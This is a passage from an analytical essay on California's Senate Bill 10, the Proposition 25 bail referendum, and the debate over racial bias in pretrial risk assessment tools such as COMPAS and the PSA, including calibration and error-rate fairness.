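White also contrasts an original bill without compulsory risk tools with a final one that required them, but the March 2017 text already required them. The rewritten bill abolished cash bail, which the earlier bill had kept as a last resort, and gave prosecutors and judges much wider grounds for detention. It also removed most of the checks on the tools. The AI Now Institute (2018) and six allied groups listed the missing checks in a letter about the court rules that would carry out the law. Earlier versions had required tools to be equally accurate for all racial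 groups and to be tested for biased predictions. They had also required tools to distinguish people who wilfully skipped court from people who missed it for other reasons, and had called for courts to report the demographics of those they released and detained. The final law required only that research show a tool to be accurate and reliable, and that the tool "minimize bias".

### Three weeks at the California ACLU

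The equal-accuracy requirement was still in the bill on 30 July 2018, when the national ACLU joined more than 100 groups in urging jurisdictions not to replace cash bail with risk tools. The trade magazine Government Technology covered the apparent conflict in a story carried on the Rosenberg Foundation's website as *Civil Rights Groups Call for Reforms on Use of Algorithms*. The reporter counted three of the bill's sponsors among the signatories: the California ACLU, the Ella Baker Center and De-Bug.

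Natasha Minsker, who directed the California ACLU's policy centre, defended Senate Bill 10 the day after the statement came out, saying it was "consistent with this call" and included the reforms the groups had asked for. At the time, the bill did include much of the transparency and testing the groups wanted for existing tools, but it also required every county to have a tool, which they opposed.

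Minsker added that her organisation remained "committed to passing SB 10". About two weeks later, Hertzberg unveiled the rewritten version, and the ACLU of California dropped its sponsorship and declared itself neutral. It praised the senator for ending an abusive industry but wanted independent pretrial agencies, stronger due process and data that would let outsiders check for racial bias. On 20 August, the directors of its three affiliates moved from neutral to opposed because the bill could not guarantee "a substantial reduction in pretrial detention".

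The California ACLU therefore went from sponsor to opponent in three weeks. It had accepted compulsory risk tools for more than a year, and neither of its August statements gave the tools themselves as the reason for withdrawing its support. This is good evidence that the organisation changed its position because the bill changed. The national statement may still have made the rewritten bill harder to accept, especially as the bill had lost the safeguards that Minsker had just been citing.

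Other former supporters reacted similarly. Raj Jayadev, director of Silicon Valley De-Bug, told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that grassroots groups had "pushed the boulder up the hill" before the amendments, which they considered a bait-and-switch. De-Bug's *Letter of Opposition to California's False Bail Reform Bill (SB10)* objected first to the wider detention and then to risk tools "without the safeguards and tools that would mitigate" the harm. At that point, De-Bug was still asking for limits on the tools.

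At least one group, JustLeadershipUSA, had a different history. JustLeadershipUSA (2018) announced on 16 August that it "continues to oppose" the bill, which it said had gone from bad to worse, because it would put "racist risk assessment technology" in every county. White includes Human Rights Watch among the bill's early supporters, but the group is not on the Senate committee's list from April 2017. In a December 2018 letter, Human Rights Watch objected to both the law's risk tools and the unchecked discretion it gave judges.

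### The bargain and the referendum

Law enforcement gained from the same changes that hurt the reformers. KQED's *Bill to End Bail in California Headed to Gov. Brown's Desk* reports that the statewide groups for sheriffs, prosecutors and police chiefs moved from opposed to neutral after the bill was rewritten. Sean Hoffman, the prosecutors' lobbyist, said that the power to seek preventive detention "gives us an opportunity that we don't currently have", and he was glad that a judge would make the decision, "not just an algorithm". CSAC's *Governor Signs Legislation Reforming Bill System* (2018) notes that the new design followed the recommendations of a working group appointed by the Chief Justice.

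Some of the original coalition still supported the amended bill. Tia Orr, a representative of SEIU California, told KPBS, a San Diego broadcaster, that the union still wanted to stop people with "deep pockets" from buying their way out whatever they had done. Disability Rights California (2018) wrote in support because the bail system was unfair to poor people and people of color. Some legislators voted for the bill despite reservations. Assemblyman David Chiu, a Democrat, conceded that it "might not be the perfect bill", and his fellow Democrat Reggie Jones-Sawyer expected to return to the subject the next year.

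The Assembly passed the bill 42 to 31 on the day it was amended, according to the official record reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB10*. Reporters that night gave the count as 41 to 27. The Senate agreed the next day by 26 to 12, and Brown signed the bill on 28 August.

Even the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, the main sponsor of risk tools, had doubts. On 24 August it applauded the bill for ending money bail and requiring risk assessments, but warned that the scope for preventive detention "could swallow the bill's good intentions". Hertzberg promised another bill, which became Senate Bill 36, on racial bias in the tools.

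The law was to take effect on 1 October 2019. Bail companies gathered signatures for a referendum, which in California lets voters approve or cancel a new law. The referendum qualified in January 2019, which put the law on hold until the vote, so no county ever operated under it. The measure went on the November 2020 ballot as Proposition 25.

### What Yes and No would have done

A Yes vote would have put Senate Bill 10 into effect, while a No vote cancelled it and kept the existing system of cash bail, release on a promise to return, and the risk tools that most counties already used.

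The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018) required jails to release most misdemeanor arrestees within 12 hours, without a risk assessment. The exceptions included people arrested for domestic violence or stalking and anyone with three or more warrants for missing court in the past year. Court staff or a county agency, such as the probation department, would assess everyone else using a tool from a list kept by the Judicial Council. Staff would combine the score with other information and put the person in one of three categories.

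Staff would have to release low-risk people before their first court hearing, generally within 24 hours and at most 36, without asking a judge. This would cover many lower-level felonies. For medium-risk people, each court would write its own rule on whom staff could release. The court could add exclusions but could not exclude all medium-risk people. Nobody would have to pay for an electronic monitor or any other condition of release.

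Even a judge could not release high-risk people before their first hearing. People arrested for serious or violent felonies also stayed in jail until then, whatever their score. At the hearing, the judge had to release the defendant on the least restrictive conditions that would work, unless the prosecutor asked for preventive detention. The prosecutor could ask if the crime involved violence or the defendant had another felony case pending. The prosecutor could also ask if there was "substantial reason to believe" that no conditions would be enough, a ground that could fit almost anyone. A detention hearing had to follow within three court days, and the judge could hold the defendant in the meantime. To keep someone in jail until trial, the judge needed clear and convincing evidence.

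Under the statute, a high risk score alone was not enough to detain someone, so KQED went too far in reporting that high-risk people would generally stay in jail until trial. A high score helped the prosecutor because a high-risk person with another factor, such as a serious felony conviction in the past five years, was presumed too dangerous to release unless the defence showed otherwise. An accusation of a violent felony created the same presumption without any score.

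Because the 22-year-old arrested for theft had another charge pending, he could not have received the 12-hour release or release by staff, however low his score. In courts that chose to offer a review before the first hearing, a judge could have released him then if the pending case was a misdemeanor and his score was not high. At the hearing, he would have gone home unless the prosecutor moved to detain him, which the prosecutor was allowed to do. Under the March 2017 bill, no judge could have ordered him detained until trial, because he was not accused of violence or threats. Under the existing system, he could have left within hours if his family had the money.

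Forecasts suggested that the law would put fewer people in jail overall. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020), the state's neutral analysis for voters, forecast that lower jail populations would save counties perhaps the high tens of millions of dollars a year. It also forecast new costs to the state and counties in the mid hundreds of millions. The Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* reported an analysis of 2015 arrests by the Public Policy Institute of California, a nonpartisan research group. About 142,500 people arrested for misdemeanors, or 39.6 percent, would have been released within 12 hours instead of waiting two days or more. About 3,000 people accused of felonies, who had bailed out within hours, would have had to wait up to 36 hours for an assessment. More Black and Latino people would also have gone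 home sooner.

These estimates count against the reformers who predicted more jailing, but not decisively. The institute's figures mostly cover the first two days after arrest. Those reformers worried about the months after that, when the outcome would depend on how often prosecutors asked for detention and judges agreed. The Legislative Analyst said it was unclear how many people the courts would release.

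### The two coalitions

The reasons in the table come from the 2020 campaign unless a date shows otherwise. The California Secretary of State's *Prop 25* is the official voter guide page with each side's arguments.

| Member | Vote | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor Gavin Newsom | Yes | The law would help root out racial inequity and bias in the justice system | Los Angeles Times |
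| Democratic Party and legislators such as Rob Bonta | Yes | Bonta accepted that police had over-arrested some communities, but thought public checks could correct the tools | White |
| SEIU California, a union with many public employees | Yes | Release should depend on risk, not money (2018) | KPBS |
| John Arnold, funder of the PSA | Yes | His foundation welcomed the end of money bail and required risk assessment, despite fears about detention (2018) | Laura and John Arnold Foundation |
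| Steve and Connie Ballmer, philanthropists | Yes | Too many people who are no danger wait in jail because they cannot afford bail | Los Angeles Times |
| Californians for Safety and Justice | Yes | Jail space should go to dangerous people instead of poor ones | California Secretary of State |
| Anti-Recidivism Coalition | Yes | It wanted no risk tool at all, but thought reform had to start by ending cash bail | White |
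| Bail companies | No | The law would free violent criminals and destroy thousands of businesses | Los Angeles Times |
| More than two dozen sheriffs | No | Orange County's sheriff said bail was an important way to get defendants back to court | Los Angeles Times |
| Crime Victims Alliance | No | Bail makes defendants face their day in court | California Secretary of State |
| California State Conference of the NAACP | No | Computer models discriminate against people of color | California Secretary of State |
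| ACLU of Southern California | No | The tools are biased by race and class | Los Angeles Times |
| California Attorneys for Criminal Justice | No | Courts could hold more people without bail, relying on an untrustworthy algorithm | Los Angeles Times |
| Human Rights Watch | No | Biased tools, almost unlimited power for judges to detain, and more money for probation departments | Human Rights Watch |

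The sheriffs thought the law would release too many people, while Human Rights Watch thought it would jail too many. They could both oppose it because they did not have to agree on what should come next. Human Rights Watch said in its announcement that it also opposed the bail industry's efforts to keep the old system.

Reformers mostly agreed about the tools but disagreed about which bad system, cash bail or its replacement, would be easier to get rid of. Sam Lewis, who ran the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, told White that he "would actually like to have it where there is no assessment tool". He supported Yes because he thought that if cash bail survived this vote, it would outlast him. Raphling supported No because he thought a Yes would leave California stuck with the new system "for a generation at least".

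At least four of the nine original sponsors continued to support the law or had someone on staff who publicly defended it: the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, Californians for Safety and Justice, SEIU California and the Western Center on Law & Poverty, whose policy advocate signed a ballot argument for it. At least two, De-Bug and the California ACLU, had withdrawn their support before it passed. Both sides cited the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 in support of their position. Newsom presented the law as part of the unfinished fight for equality, while Human Rights Watch thought the protests called for bolder change than "exchanging one bad process for another".

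In the official voter guide, the No argument had six headings, one of which was about algorithms and bias. The other five covered the right to post bail, public safety, defendants who skip court, cost, and court delays. The argument did not mention the wider power to detain, which had led the California ACLU to withdraw its support. Quentin Kopp, a retired judge who signed the argument, had nearly the opposite worry, that a relative in jail would be "at the mercy of computers" and unable to speak directly to a judge.

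The Yes side did not mention risk tools in its opening argument. In its rebuttal, it told voters that "computer algorithms don't make the decisions, judges do". This was correct about detention until trial but misleading about the first day or two after arrest, when staff using the tool could release a low-risk person without a judge and no judge could release a high-risk one. The No side's phrase "automated system" was less accurate still, because judges would decide every contested case under the law.

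The No side also tied the law to the pandemic, when courts had temporarily set bail at zero for some offences. Don Barnes, the sheriff of Orange County, said that 31 percent of people released there under the emergency order had committed new crimes. He gave no rate for similar people who had paid bail, so the figure shows little about how much crime bail prevents. The Yes campaign replied that zero bail was a temporary health measure unrelated to the proposition.

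### The money

The Los Angeles Times reported in September that supporters had raised about $8.3 million and the bail industry had contributed $9 million. Most of the supporters' money came from Steve and Connie Ballmer, who had given $2.5 million each, and John Arnold, who had given $1.5 million. By late October, according to White, Arnold had given $5 million and his political committee another $500,000, while entities linked to the Ballmers had given $6 million.

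These donors alone had put in at least $11.5 million, more than the bail industry's September total. The two figures are five weeks apart and neither covers the end of the campaign, so they do not show which side spent more overall. But they make it unlikely that the bail companies won simply because their opponents lacked money. The companies had far more at stake. They had collected about $560 million in fees in California in 2018, so $9 million was under 2 percent of that year's fees.

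### What voters rejected

The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020) recorded 7,232,380 Yes votes (43.6 percent) and 9,358,226 No votes (56.4 percent). In October 2019, the University of California, Berkeley, had polled likely voters for the Los Angeles Times and found that 39 percent wanted to keep the law, 32 percent wanted to overturn it, and 29 percent were undecided. If everyone who had an opinion in 2019 had stuck to it, about five in six of the undecided would have had to vote No to produce the final result. Some people surely changed their minds, and the pandemic and the protests came between the poll and the vote. Still, the law's early lead was small, and its support grew by less than five percentage points.

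Some voters may still have been undecided when they cast their ballots. Almost 1.2 million people who voted in the election recorded no valid vote on Proposition 25, more than on any of the other eleven statewide measures. It was also the last measure in numerical order, so fatigue may explain some of the missing votes.

Proposition 25 lost even though the Democratic governor supported it and Joe Biden won 63.5 percent of the state's vote, some 20 points more than the Yes side received. About 11.1 million people voted for Biden, while about 8.4 million either voted Yes or recorded no valid vote on the measure. At least 2.7 million Biden voters must therefore have voted No, which is more than a quarter of the No vote.

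On the same ballot, 58.6 percent of voters supported letting people on parole vote (Proposition 17), and 61.7 percent rejected new restrictions on parole (Proposition 20), so the electorate did not want harsher criminal justice across the board. By the same arithmetic, at least 1.9 million people voted against both Proposition 20 and Senate Bill 10 (Proposition 25). They might have distrusted the algorithm or the judges, disliked the cost, or seen no reason to give up bail.

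The county results suggest that many No voters wanted to keep cash bail or feared crime. Nine counties voted for the parole restrictions, and Proposition 25 got no more than a third of the vote in any of them. Lassen County, in the rural north-east, had the state's highest support for the restrictions (60.4 percent) and its lowest for Proposition 25 (18.8 percent). Probably few people there voted No because risk scores might send too many Black defendants to jail. Proposition 25 won in ten counties, nearly all in or near the San Francisco Bay Area, with its best result, 61.3 percent, in Marin. All ten rejected the parole restrictions by wide margins.

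Los Angeles County's vote is harder to explain. There, 65.5 percent of voters rejected the parole restrictions, compared with 63.7 percent in Santa Clara County. But Proposition 25 won a narrow majority in Santa Clara and only 45.3 percent in Los Angeles. Reformers had rallied against the bill outside the criminal courthouse in downtown Los Angeles, so their objections may have had more influence there. The two counties also differ in income, ethnicity and many other ways, and county totals cannot show why individuals voted as they did.

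The objection to judges' power to detain probably persuaded the fewest ordinary voters, because it was not in the official No argument. The objection to algorithms may have persuaded many more, since the No campaign put "computer-generated profiling" in the short summary printed for every voter in the voter guide. But in the same sentence the campaign also objected to the cost and to losing the option to post bail, so a voter persuaded by that sentence could have been responding to any of the three.

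The 2019 poll cannot separate these motives either, since pollsters asked about keeping or cancelling the whole law. The ballot combined the end of cash bail, compulsory risk tools, wider detention and several hundred million dollars of spending, and voters had to accept or reject them together. Voters who wanted algorithms out of the courts could not vote for that, since most counties would have kept them under either result. Lewis and Raphling both wanted a pretrial system without the tools, but they recommended opposite votes. To learn what Californians thought of the algorithm, pollsters would have had to ask about it separately, for instance by asking about the same law without the risk tool, or about the March 2017 bill, which had the tool but narrow limits on detention.

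## The view that evidence of racial bias changed minds

The simplest explanation for the reversal is that supporters learned they had been wrong about whether the tools were racially biased. In 2015 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation told courts that its tool was race-neutral, and little research contradicted it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that Sarah Desmarais, who reviewed 19 risk tools with Jay Singh in 2013, could not find any substantial set of American studies on racial bias in the scores. ProPublica studied a popular score in 2016 and found that its errors were unequal, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. More research followed, and groups that cared about racial justice withdrew their support.

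Some of the groups' own statements fit this account, including the Pretrial Justice Institute's admission of error and the defenders' reference to new concerns about race. But if evidence of bias changed these groups' minds, they should have seen it before they changed their positions, and it should have applied to the tools they had supported.

### What ProPublica measured

COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to court records up to 1 April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

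The reporters counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count. They calculated error rates for 7,214 people, treating any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe calls medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives their results for the two largest racial groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
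|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **New arrests among those scored medium or high** | **63%** | **59%** |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who were labelled high risk. For Black defendants, it was 805 out of 1,795. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who were labelled low risk. COMPAS's false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, while its false negative rate was much higher for white defendants.

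Black defendants were also 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later arrests. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so this gap presumably came from its other questions or from details of people's records that the reporters' model left out.

The study had two weaknesses as evidence about bail. It followed people for two years, but a case may be over in months, so many of the arrests could have come after the pretrial period. The reporters also didn't analyse COMPAS's separate score for the risk of missing court, which is one of the two things a bail judge needs to know.

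### Northpointe's reply and the reanalyses

Northpointe replied that its test was equally predictive for both races. ProPublica agreed that about 60 percent of the people with higher scores were arrested again, whatever their race, but objected to how the wrong scores were distributed between the races. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also acknowledged a small mistake in the time intervals for four of 10,985 defendants, which did not change the result.

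In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded that the reporters had used faulty statistics and had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS. They argued that the right test was calibration, which means that people with the same score have the predicted outcome at the same rate in every group. Lowenkamp was one of the PSA's two developers, so he had a professional interest in the reputation of risk scores, though COMPAS was not his product.

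Academics without that connection got the same result on calibration. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that among Broward defendants who scored 7, police later arrested 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants.

But ProPublica's finding also held up. Critics had said that its definition of high risk was too loose, so Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried a stricter one. Large gaps in the error rates remained, as they did among people with few prior offences. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

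Three years after the story, Barenstein (2019) reported the most serious error in its data in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The reporters could not have followed people assessed after 1 April 2014 for two years, but they kept those whom police had arrested again and dropped the rest. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The false positive rate did not change, because it depends only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rate barely changed. The error had a larger effect on the share of high scorers who reoffend, the kind of figure Northpointe had relied on.

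So COMPAS was calibrated, at least approximately, and its error rates were very unequal.

### How a calibrated tool makes unequal errors

A hypothetical tool labels each defendant in two groups of 1,000 as either high risk or low risk. In both groups, police later arrest 60 percent of the people labelled high risk and 20 percent of those labelled low risk, so the tool is calibrated. The overall rearrest rate is 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B.

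These figures determine how many people get each label. Let *h* be the number of people in a group labelled high risk. In group A, 0.6*h* + 0.2(1,000 − *h*) must equal 500, so *h* is 750. In group B the total must be 300, so *h* is 250.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| – rearrested | 450 | 150 |
| – not rearrested | 300 | 100 |
| Labelled low risk | 250 | 750 |
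| – rearrested | 50 | 150 |
| – not rearrested | 200 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | **300 of 500 = 60%** | **100 of 700 = 14%** |
| **False negative rate** | **50 of 500 = 10%** | **150 of 300 = 50%** |

A person in group A who would not be rearrested is about four times as likely to be labelled high risk as such a person in group B, even though the tool applies the same standard to everyone. In both groups, 40 percent of the people labelled high risk are false alarms, meaning they would not be rearrested. Group A has three times as many people with that label, so it has three times as many false alarms. It also has fewer people who would not be rearrested, so the false alarms are a larger share of them.

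Suppose officials decide that group A's false positive rate must also be 14 percent. The tool can't identify which of the 750 high-risk people will avoid rearrest, so the officials would have to relabel about 571 of them, chosen at random, as low risk. Group A would then have 821 people labelled low risk, and police would later arrest about 48 percent of them, compared with 20 percent in group B. A judge who knew this would have reason to be more wary of a low-risk defendant from group A, so the label would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. The false negative rates would still be unequal, since 79 percent of the people in group A who are later rearrested would now be labelled low risk.

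Chouldechova expressed the conflict as an equation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is a group's overall rearrest rate, PPV is the share of its members rated high-risk who are rearrested, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. For group A, the formula gives an FPR of 1 × 2/3 × 0.9, or 60 percent. For group B, it gives 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.5, or about 14 percent. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of *p*, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, *p* was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so any tool with the same PPV for both races would have had a different FPR, FNR or both.

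In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general result that covers scores with any number of levels. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three only when the data are close to one of those two exceptions.

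### Which kind of fairness matters

Since a tool cannot have both properties, someone has to choose between them on grounds other than mathematics. Corbett-Davies and colleagues saw a strong case for judging everyone by one threshold, because it holds people to the same standard regardless of race. They applied a single threshold to 3,377 Broward defendants, using a risk model they had trained to predict violent crime. Detaining the riskiest 30 percent would have meant detaining 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for violence, 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants would have been detained.

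To equalise those last two figures, a court would need a different threshold for each race. The researchers estimated that if the number of people in jail stayed the same, violent crime by released defendants would rise by 7 percent, and 14 percent of the people in jail would be relatively low risk.

The case for equal error rates rests on how errors affect defendants. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, people in one group who are not rearrested receive an average extra penalty, compared with such people in the other group, equal to the difference in penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score in Broward County had meant ten more days in jail, Black defendants who were never rearrested would have spent about two days longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who were never rearrested. Chouldechova thought the best approach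 in some cases might be to drop the requirement that a high score mean exactly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups. In the Broward data, relaxing that requirement even slightly left much more room to adjust the error rates.

Calibration also doesn't rule out discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagined an official who wants to release every white defendant in a place where 20 percent of each race reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with a 10, 20 or 40 percent risk, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20 percent. These scores are calibrated, but if the court detains everyone above 30 percent, it detains only Black people.

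Supporters and critics could thus disagree about whether the same tool was neutral or biased even when both had their numbers right. The matching outcomes in Kentucky that defenders cited in 2017 were evidence that the PSA was calibrated, not that its error rates were equal.

### When arrests are a poor measure of crime

All of this depends on new arrests accurately showing who reoffended. Critics of the tools also argue that arrests are biased, and if they are right, neither kind of fairness solves the problem.

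Suppose that half the people in groups A and B commit a new crime, but police catch every offender in group A and only three in five in group B. The recorded rearrest rates are then 50 and 30 percent, as in the example. The tool is still perfectly calibrated to arrests, but it makes group A look more dangerous when it isn't. Equalising the false positive rates would not correct this, because 200 of the 700 people in group B who were not rearrested did commit a crime.

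Chouldechova acknowledged that using arrest records to measure reoffending could undermine tests of fairness, including her own. In 2015 American police solved 46 percent of reported violent crimes and 19.4 percent of reported property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. If the chance of being caught differs by race, the error rates ProPublica published could be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which from arrest records.

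The Pretrial Justice Institute made this argument factor by factor in its November 2020 paper. It cited research showing that using and selling drugs are about equally common among Black and white people, yet police arrest Black people for drug offences at 2.7 times the rate for white people. In Wisconsin, white defendants were 25 percent more likely than Black defendants to have prosecutors drop or reduce their most serious charge. In San Francisco, cases took an average of 90 days for Black defendants and 77.5 days for white defendants. A new arrest during an open case counts as an arrest with a charge pending, so a longer case leaves more time for one to occur. That factor accounted for three of the 22-year-old's seven new-arrest points on the PSA.

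Some of the institute's examples do not apply to the PSA, which does not factor in employment or drug use. The rest show that its inputs can be biased, but not how much that bias changes anyone's score. The drug figures are the strongest evidence because they compare arrests with actual behavior.

Researchers who defend the tools mostly accept this criticism. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) agreed that any assessment based on official records will have some bias, and recommended checking the tools against convictions, filed charges or people's own reports of what they had done. Convictions and charges usually begin with an arrest, so only the self-reports would largely avoid the influence of policing. Desmarais and colleagues' main answer was that judges read the same records. A judge may give a long list of arrests too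 much weight, and no one can look up how much, whereas anyone can inspect the points in a published formula.

### Whether the dates and the tools fit

ProPublica's story and all three papers on conflicting kinds of fairness were available by February 2017, a few months before the defenders' endorsement and the Harris–Paul bill. If the COMPAS findings were enough to change these groups' minds, it is odd that several of them backed the tools, or a bill that favoured such tools, a year after those findings were published.

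A delay alone doesn't rule out that organisations learned from the evidence, since they can take years to change a policy. New information also arrived in the meantime, such as the persistent racial disparities that the Pretrial Justice Institute cited. But this evidence concerned what courts did with the tools, which ProPublica had not studied.

COMPAS also differs from the tools that most of these groups had promoted. It uses more than 100 factors, while the PSA uses nine. According to Desmarais and colleagues, studies of other pretrial tools have not consistently replicated ProPublica's results, and some found the predictions more accurate for people of colour than for white people.

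This reply is weaker than it looks, because a tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still give one of them far more false alarms, as COMPAS did. It correctly ranked the risk of two defendants of the same race about 62 percent of the time, whether they were Black or white. Likewise, wherever police rearrest Black and white defendants at different overall rates, a PSA score that means the same thing for both groups will have unequal error rates. A supporter who understood this in 2017 would have had good reason to doubt the claim of race neutrality without any new study of the PSA.

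However, unequal errors are a reason to drop a tool only if whatever replaces it does better, so they would not have been a reason in themselves to prefer judges. Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that their result holds whether an algorithm or human decision-makers assign the risk. A judge who sorts defendants into safe and dangerous without a tool faces the same conflict, but leaves no scores for a reporter to analyse.

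### The researchers' open letter

James Austin, Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan drafted an open letter in reply to the institute's November 2020 paper. Eighteen other researchers endorsed the letter, including Lowenkamp and Brian Lovins, who later studied the PSA in Multnomah County. The Utah Judicial Council's *Meeting Agenda* (2021) reproduces the letter and the paper because a state court committee was to discuss both in its annual review of the PSA.

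The researchers shared the institute's goals of detaining few people and giving them proper hearings, but disagreed that the tools stood in the way. They wrote that decades of research had found statistical predictions more accurate than professional judgment, and that bail judges often have only a few minutes per case. To show that a tool makes racial disparities worse, someone has to compare decisions made with and without it, since differences in scores are not enough. The researchers also asked what judges would use if charges and criminal records were too biased to consider. The institute's own alternative, detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, also relied on the charge, which its paper had listed among the biased factors.

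The letter made an important error in stating that the Pretrial Justice Institute had based its claim of racial bias on a single study, ProPublica's. The institute had cited a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City, as well as the research on policing, charging and sentencing. In the New York study, a hypothetical tool would have labelled 23 percent of Black defendants who were not rearrested as high risk, compared with 10 percent of white ones. ProPublica found the same kind of gap, and the same arithmetic could explain this one. In the journal version of the letter, Desmarais and colleagues wrote only that concerns about bias "often center around" the ProPublica investigation.

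The two sides disagreed less about accuracy than they seemed to. The institute noted that the PSA scored 0.644 for predicting missed court dates. This means that, given one defendant who missed court and one who did not, the tool assigns the higher risk to the one who missed court about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Researchers in many disciplines consider a score below 0.70 poor, though some researchers consider 0.64 acceptable in criminal justice.

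The institute also argued that the tools cannot reliably predict violence, since more than nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for a violent offence before trial. The researchers answered that several tools predict violence much better than chance. Both statements can be true because violence before trial is rare. For example, if 2 percent of all defendants and 8 percent of those with a flag were arrested for violence, people with a flag would be four times as likely as defendants overall to be arrested for it, but 92 in every 100 of them would not be. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how the court treats people with a flag.

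Experts disagreed on this, so an organisation that looked to them for guidance could find support for either position. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the 27 academics who opposed the tools in July 2019 had written that no available tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. But an expert could accept that the data are biased and still defend the tools. Mayson headed the first part of *Bias In, Bias Out* "the impossibility of race neutrality", and still endorsed the letter defending them.

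### The reasons the institute gave

The institute admitted a mistake and later published its research in a paper, which should make it the best case for this explanation, but the paper came nine months after the decision. In *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a web page introducing the paper, the institute's staff wrote that their opposition was "primarily driven" by a commitment to antiracism and by the recognition that the tools do not adequately address bias in the system. The paper puts racial equity "first and foremost" and presents the research on accuracy as additional support.

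Someone persuaded by ProPublica's error rates would want to see the PSA's, and might support a tool with better ones. The institute's objection applied whatever a tool's error rates were, because every tool the institute knew of learned from police and court records. This position is coherent, and showing that a tool is calibrated doesn't answer it. But some of the evidence for it was old. The institute's source on racial differences in arrests was a review of 23 studies of arrests between 1977 and 2004, well before the PSA existed. The staff seem to have changed how much weight they gave to such facts.

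Learning from evidence explains fairly well why the defenders revised their position, since they had made their support depend on a tool's likely local effects. It also explains why the Arnold Foundation made more modest claims, if the foundation was responding to the research and not just to its critics. It does not explain why the California ACLU still accepted compulsory tools two years after ProPublica's story, or why court administrators with access to the same studies kept their position. Even Chouldechova, who had shown why the error rates could not be equal, ended her paper by warning against abandoning data-driven tools because of "negative headlines".

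## The view that reformers rejected the terms of reform, not only the algorithm

Many critics of the tools say that research on bias was only part of their reason for opposing them. They say they had always wanted fewer people in jail and less racial inequality, and turned against risk scores when officials began offering them instead of those changes. In July 2018 The Leadership Conference presented the joint statement as a response to tools adopted "as a substitution for ending money bail". In a 2019 guide for organisers, the Community Justice Exchange, which works with local bail funds, blamed court administrators and some legislators for promoting this "substitution" narrative.

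*Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Robinson and Koepke, 2019) made the case most fully. Robinson and Koepke worked at Upturn, a Washington nonprofit, and had helped to develop the 2018 statement whose position the brief explained. The MacArthur Foundation commissioned the brief, and the panel that criticised its drafts included Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan, who defended the tools against the Pretrial Justice Institute a year later.

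Robinson and Koepke wrote that outright opposition to the tools had formed over the previous three years, partly because other reformers had adopted them so quickly. They also attributed the opposition to a widespread belief that the tools were a "necessary component" of fair pretrial release, a phrase they took from the defenders' 2017 endorsement.

### Why a better formula was not enough

Advocates who think the bail system is unconstitutional want more than small adjustments to it. They also know reformers have limited money, time and attention from legislators. A county might spend two years choosing a tool, training judges and writing release rules, then have little time or money left for ending cash bail or guaranteeing proper hearings. Robinson and Koepke present this as a fear and do not show how often it happens. Something close to it happened in California, when legislators kept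 the compulsory tools in Senate Bill 10 but dropped the narrow limits on detention.

A second complaint is that the tools predict the wrong thing. A judge may need to know whether someone will flee, but developers only have records of missed court dates. Most people who miss court do so because they missed a bus, could not find childcare or leave work, or misread the schedule, not because they fled. The 22-year-old arrested for theft got two of his four missed-court points for missing one date last year, and he would have got them whether he had left the state or overslept.

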